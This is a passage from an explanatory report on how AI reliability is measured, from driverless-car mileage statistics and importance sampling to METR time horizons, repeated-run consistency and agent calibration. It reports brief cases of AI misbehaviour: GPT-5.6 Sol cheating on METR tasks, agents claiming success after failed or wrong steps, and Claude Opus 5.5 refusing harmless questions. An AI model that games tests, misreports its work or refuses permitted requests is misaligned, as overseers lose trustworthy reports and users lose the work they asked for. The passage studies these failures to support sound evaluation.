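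The tests must also resemble real use, and at very low failure rates even a tiny difference between the two matters. Suppose one mile in ten million on real roads contains a situation that never came up in testing, and that the car kills someone in one of every five such miles. That adds two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, and more of the same testing would not reveal it.

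Finally, the system has to stay the same during testing, but developers keep updating driverless cars, and an accident is one of the strongest reasons to do so. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that redesigning a car after a fatal crash could make the data on fatal crashes obsolete.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

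RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, one of the researchers who revisited the RAND problem called this assumption unrealistic, because any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the car before it reaches the road.

Bayesian statistics can take that confidence into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But hardly anyone knows enough to write down a full prior. When testing produces few or no failures, the details an assessor makes up to complete the prior can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend.

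In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that a car has met its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from simulations and from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The assessor has no opinion on how far the car exceeds or misses the goal.

The method then uses the prior that fits this partial belief and gives the least confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers. With no deaths in the record, that prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts the full 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it, and the other 10% just above the rate of human drivers, because an unsafe car with that rate is the most likely to pass the test by luck.

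All that remains is to compare those two rates. Let *θ* be the prior confidence, *ε* the goal and *p* the human death rate per mile. After *n* miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

For a confidence of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, this works out as

*n* ≈ [ln 19 − ln(*θ* ÷ (1 − *θ*))] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 50%, it needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's, and with 10%, it needs 476 million. The method therefore reduces testing only for assessors with good reason for optimism, and increases it for the rest.

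Prior confidence also reduces the testing needed for everyday targets. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the refund agent makes no more than one mistake in 10,000 refunds, about 830 correct refunds in a row, instead of 3,000, are enough to support the 99.9% claim.

A single death in the record greatly changes the mileage required. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the claim to be supported is a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, and one death has occurred. An ordinary Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion. With a death in the record, the conservative method's least favourable prior is one in which any car that meets the goal is almost perfect. Such a car is very unlikely to have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence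 that the car does not meet the goal. The requirement also depends on the lowest death rate the assessor thinks possible. Zhao and colleagues set this at one death per million billion miles. If it were one per thousand billion, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

The method can be extended to cars that get new software or move to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no road testing. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding goal but is only 80%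 confident that the update did no harm. So a company that updates its cars often gains a lot from good evidence that each update is harmless.

The weak point is the prior confidence. The engineering goal in these examples is about one death in nine billion miles, and it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a largely learned system had achieved it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding adequate support for such strong beliefs needs further research. Their method prevents the assessor from adding unjustified detail to a prior belief, but it can't correct one that was too optimistic.

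### Why fewer take-overs do not prove safety

Test cars usually carry a safety driver, who takes control when something goes wrong. Companies that test in California have to report these take-overs, known as disengagements. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes and have become rarer over time. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of data from Waymo, the driverless-car company that began at Google, to model this trend and forecast future disengagements. They found the forecasts useful for planning further tests but rejected them as evidence that a car is safe.

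The take-over rate is an imperfect measure of a car's safety, partly because it depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a real danger. As the car improves, the driver is likely to trust it more and watch the road less closely, so take-overs could become rarer even in situations that are as dangerous as before. Using the take-over rate as a safety score would also reward companies for reducing take-overs, even if the danger stayed the same.

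The other reason is that a good average trend doesn't guarantee that the latest update improved the car. If an update made the car much worse, the forecast wouldn't change until failures started to appear.

Most take-overs would not have ended in a crash, so comparing driverless cars' take-over rate with human drivers' crash rate is weak evidence of which is safer. The comparison is still tempting because little other data was public for a long time. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares one take-over per 50,000 miles for the best driverless cars with one crash per 530,000 miles for American drivers, and concludes that the cars were substantially less safe, though it mentions that critics consider the take-over rate biased.

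### Simulation and accelerated testing

By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is 36 times the distance that RAND's best case requires, but it is evidence about simulated traffic, not real traffic. A situation that nobody put into the simulator can't cause a failure there, so the earlier example of the one dangerous mile in ten million applies to simulators as much as to test tracks.

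Ordinary driving is also mostly uneventful, even in a simulator, so a fast computer still spends nearly all its time on miles that provide no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues made dangerous situations more common, then corrected their results for the increase. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving and used reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding vehicles when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. To make the learning feasible, they discarded the moments when no crash was close, which removed 99.3% of the training data in one experiment.

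A crash in this traffic can't count as a full crash, because the test made it more likely. The method, known as importance sampling, gives each crash a weight equal to

(chance of this sequence of events in natural traffic) ÷ (chance of it in the test)

If a certain lane change happens once in 100,000 encounters in natural traffic and once in 100 in the test, a crash that follows from it counts as one-thousandth of a crash. On average, the weighted total equals the total in simulated natural traffic.

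The team tried the method on a simulated two-lane highway, with each test covering 400 metres. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural simulated traffic. After weighting, the accelerated tests gave a crash rate that agreed with the natural one. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million ordinary tests, enough for about 30 crashes, but only about 91,000 accelerated ones. The same traffic worked almost as well on a second driving model without being retrained, speeding up its evaluation by a factor of about 1,000. This makes the method attractive for checking updates, since a developer can repeat the same tests on every new version. The team also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles.

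The weights correct for how often an event happens, but only if the simulated traffic can produce that event. The US National Science Foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says that the researchers focused on moving objects and the shape of the road, and that others could extend the approach to weather. The method therefore speeds up measurement of the crash rate in the simulator, but developers still need data from real roads to learn how close that rate is to the one on real roads.

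### Mathematical proof

Formal verification does not rely on sampling. An engineer states a property precisely, for example that a car's controller never accelerates when its sensors indicate an object within ten metres. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given range. If it succeeds, the proof covers even inputs that were never tested, so the 3/*p* rule is not needed for that property.

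Neural networks are hard to verify partly because of their size. In many of them, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2^1000 combinations of states, too many for any program to check one at a time. Verifiers therefore use approximations that cover many combinations at once, but if an approximation is too coarse, the verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

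The other obstacle is stating the right property to prove, and more computing power would not remove it. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Engineers can instead try to prove something narrower, such as that no slight change in brightness will alter the label on a given photograph. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the original label was right or that the network will label new photographs correctly. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues wrote that, despite intense research, nobody could yet prove the learned core of a driverless car correct.

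In *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. In a driverless car, this could mean pairing the learned software with a small, separate safety system that follows written rules and does little more than stop the car. Conventional methods can verify a system that simple. This verification can support the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires, or form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

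The backup still has to handle the learned software's mistakes, so its success rate can change when a developer retrains that software, even if the backup stays the same. A similar safeguard for the refund agent might be a fixed rule that blocks any payment above $100 until a person approves it. Even if an engineer proved that the rule always works, the agent could still send thousands of mistaken $50 refunds.

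## Tests of how wide and how long a task AI can complete

A single general-purpose AI model can now attempt almost any task done on a computer. How well it does depends on the task's type and length. A model that nearly always fixes a small bug may fail half the time at a job that would take a programmer several days.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

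A 50% success rate is too low for most uses. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how much shorter a task has to be before the agent almost always completes it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve is fitted to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

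chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*]

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so someone who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

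A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the numbers

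The trend is more certain than any one model's estimated horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by more than half. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

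With so few long tasks, the estimates for strong models became very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 hours to more than 60. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

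Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

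A doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) let difficulty rise unevenly and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for models to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

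Cheating can make a horizon impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

### From half the time to almost always

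Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the task fail, it completes the task only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's results. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

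chance of success = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

An agent succeeds half the time at one horizon length, a quarter of the time at two and an eighth of the time at three. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *p*)

The 80% success horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

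METR's published pairs allow a partial check. The table uses figures that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026, covering models released up to April. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
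| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

The constant-hazard model is too optimistic for all six AI models, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. This is weak evidence for any single AI model, since four of the six intervals include the predicted value. The six results also aren't independent, because every AI model attempted the same tasks. METR's 80% figures also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons and many raise the 80% ones, which would bring the two closer together.

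Better evidence comes from an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes how Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model, and if *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and had hardly changed as models improved. For people it was about 0.37.

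One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, which may come early even in a short task. An agent that is far into a task is probably working on one of the easier ones, so its chance of failing in the next minute is lower. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks and always completed another third, which fits this explanation.

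Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard implies a higher chance of completing very long tasks and a lower chance of completing short ones. With a 27-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 97.5% chance of completing a one-hour task. With *k* at 0.6, the chance is about 91%, so the agent fails nearly four times as often. The 80% horizon drops from 8.7 hours to about 4.1, and the 99% horizon drops from 23 minutes to about 84 seconds.

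The last of these figures is very uncertain. Ord reports that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The two curves differ widely only where there are few results. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, making it harder to design them and to time people doing them. By the 3/*p* rule, supporting a 99% success rate at a given task length would take about 300 different tasks of similar length, all completed without a failure. The whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent can't reach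 99%.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If it does, agents will eventually succeed 99% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time, but how long that takes depends heavily on which curve is right. Going from 84 seconds to 23 minutes takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the current pace.

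### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, contain everything the agent needs and mostly have answers that a program can check. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

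The November update included attempts to measure some of this. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged whether the evaluations were usable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

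Models are also improving at judgement-heavy tasks. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast models are improving.

Records from inside AI companies give a better idea of ordinary work, at least in one industry. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Since they completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is probably a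 little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure.

The gap looks larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the results expected on METR's test for the same models. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, while the expected METR horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

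Those expected horizons are extrapolations from the models' scores on a general capability index, so they may be too high. But the gap doesn't depend on them. The longest 80% horizon in the table above, 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's, even though the Claude model is older.

Naam also responds to the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which matters more at 80% than at 50%. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible to fulfil as written, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the requests. A company that hands over such work will still see those failures unless someone improves the requests first.

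### Machines that act in the physical world

A long time horizon on software tasks is not evidence of a long one in other fields, such as household robotics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, although the data for many of them were less robust than for software. METR reports that horizons followed similar exponential trends across domains but differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could manage days of work in one field and minutes in another.

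Robots are also slower to test. METR can in theory finish its more than 1,000 software runs in about a day, because many copies of an agent can work at once, each on a fresh copy of the task. A robot can only work as fast as its arms move, and someone has to reset the task before the next attempt, for example by putting the dishes back. Robots' mistakes are also harder to reverse, since a software agent can often undo a bad edit but a robot can't restore a glass it has broken.

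The number of different places in a robot test matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a robot loads the dishwasher 30 times without a failure in one kitchen that was not in its training data. By the 3/*p* rule, this supports a failure rate below 10% in that kitchen, but it is weak evidence about the kitchen next door, which may have a different dishwasher and worse light. If the robot instead succeeds once in each of ten unfamiliar kitchens, the test covers much more variety, but ten successes show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 26%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 kitchens without a failure, all representative of the homes where people will use the robot.

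## Experiments that repeat and reword the same task

A time horizon is an average over many attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow. A company whose agent handles refunds needs to know this, because the agent will get nearly the same request hundreds of times, in each customer's own words. Researchers can test this by running an agent several times on the same task, and then changing the wording or the conditions.

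### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent attempts (pass@8), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8, here 0.9^8). The pass@k metric is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a mathematician with a proof checker can. The pass^k metric is better for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt moves real money.

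Pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always completes nine and always fails the tenth, so its average pass^8 is 90%. The other has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The first agent is much easier to manage, because its owner can find the task it fails and give it to a person.

Testers estimate pass^k and pass@k by counting groups of runs. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four of those runs. Five of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All 15 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that an agent can produce solutions it does not produce consistently.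 Developers may try to close that gap with more training, but pass@k does not predict how well the training will work.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model left the right records in the database and changed nothing else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times.

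Even 20 successes out of 20 show only that the failure rate on a task is below about 14%, by the reasoning behind the 3/*p* rule.

The failures were often hard to notice from outside. In about 80% of failed attempts, on average, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, it made a valid but wrong change, sometimes while reporting success.

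### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat success rates as only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on those industries' standards to divide the reliability of software agents into four dimensions, which they measure in twelve ways.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
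| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether success survives a change in conditions | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

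"Predictability" here is narrower than the ICRC's broad sense, since it concerns only what an agent can tell its user about its own success.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to May 2026. The tasks came from GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In the airline tasks, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

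They score outcome consistency as

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent approves it in three of five identical runs. Then *p̂* is 0.6 and the score for that task is 0.2², or 0.04. If the agent approves it in four of five runs, the score is 0.36, and if the result is the same all five times, the score is 1. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score. This is deliberate, because the team wanted a measure of consistency that did not simply repeat the success rate.

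With only five runs per task, the formula would give an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss an average score of 0.2 instead of 0, because chance sometimes produces five matching results. A model also scores as less consistent when it improves from never completing a hard task to completing it half the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Another likely reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every time.

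Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Results varied even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. The team attributes the remaining variation to technical causes such as small rounding differences, which can change with how busy the servers are.

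The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The team leaves safety out of the average because a system that behaved well 99% of the time could score highly even if it caused a catastrophe in the other 1%. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

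These results come from only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and each set was tested with a single set-up of tools and instructions. The results also predate the strongest current models.

### Rewording, faults and changed formats

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its ordinary success rate and capped the result at 1. They had an AI model reword each instruction in five ways, keeping the meaning but imitating casual typing with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. They also changed formats as a software update might, for example by renaming a field or replacing "14:00" with "2:00 PM".

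Most agents coped well with faults and new formats but were more sensitive to rewording, which the team found counterintuitive. But the fault test may have been mild. In the team's published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls fail at first, but the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent.

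Rewording tasks did little harm to most leading models' performance on τ-bench, but it markedly lowered several models' performance on GAIA. An airline request allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often makes no difference. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake. Robustness to rewording in a company's booking system is therefore weak evidence of robustness on the open web.

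### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if it could identify its own failures, because it could pass the doubtful cases to a person. To do this, it needs discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Good calibration isn't enough. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every refund and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which refunds to check. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

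Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident. Discrimination on GAIA had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, and for most of them, checking the least confident answers first would have worked no better than checking at random.

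Some measured overconfidence can come from errors in the test, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Measured calibration on τ-bench improved significantly after researchers removed the faulty tasks.

Research on coding agents has found similar results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three agents estimated their chance of success after attempting 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average and succeeded 35% of the time. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Before starting, Gemini had estimated 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

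In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. All were overconfident, by between 13 and 41 percentage points, and small models were more overconfident than large ones. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that each newer Claude model it covers was less overconfident about coding tasks than the one before.

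A model can also be badly overconfident and still usefully rank problems by its chance of solving them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give an estimate for each. The estimates were much too high, but their AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen problem it solved had about a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one it did not. Someone with limited computing time could have used the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many would be solved.

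### Easy questions, sixteen times

Agent tasks have many steps, so an inconsistent result could come from the tools, the simulated customer or the model itself. Kelly and colleagues removed most of these complications in *Humanity's First Exam*, which consists of single questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

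The exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family consists of an original, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row:

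family pass^4 = product of pass^4 over the four questions

The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in single-attempt accuracy became much larger differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals to answer harmless questions explain some of that gap, since counting them as correct would raise Opus 5.5's family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

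A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. When one of the top 12 models made any errors in a family, it usually answered three of the four questions correctly every time and made all its errors on the fourth.

A question entered the exam only if it had made at least one model fail during the writing, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team did not choose questions based on those 16 models' failures.

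Four people each answered every seed question once, without a calculator or other tools, and got 90.8% right. That figure excludes questions that fewer than three of the four could answer, which the team had already dropped. Across all 315 candidate seeds, the four people got 80.3% right. The best models therefore made fewer mistakes than a person answering each question once. Nobody asked people to answer the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

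### Random errors and systematic errors

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. Taking the majority answer from several runs can correct occasional errors, but not an error the model makes every time. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right about 94% of the time.

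Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They split it as statisticians do:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average response, and variance is how much its responses differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, is 0 if every mistake is systematic and 1 if every mistake is random. On a pass-or-fail task with success rate *p*, the total error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. If an agent should always approve a refund but approves it only three times out of five, its error of 0.4 consists of 0.16 bias and 0.24 variance, so 60% of the error is random.

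The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, running each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more random its errors were. Harder questions take longer and could have explained this, so the team also compared runs of the same question. Errors were more random in runs with longer than usual reasoning than in shorter runs, although accuracy was about the same.

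The effect of model size was less clear. Random error made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' total error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The pass-or-fail formula may explain some of that increase, because it makes the random share equal to the success rate. A model that goes from solving a problem 10% of the time to 50% therefore becomes more "incoherent" as it improves. The formula doesn't explain the finding about longer reasoning as easily, because models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest.

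Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with a clear right answer and, in their view, no real flaw in the training goal. They worry that systematic error would dominate where developers specify the goal badly.

Newer models still make many systematic errors. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. In one category of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three runs, and the failures recurred from run to run.

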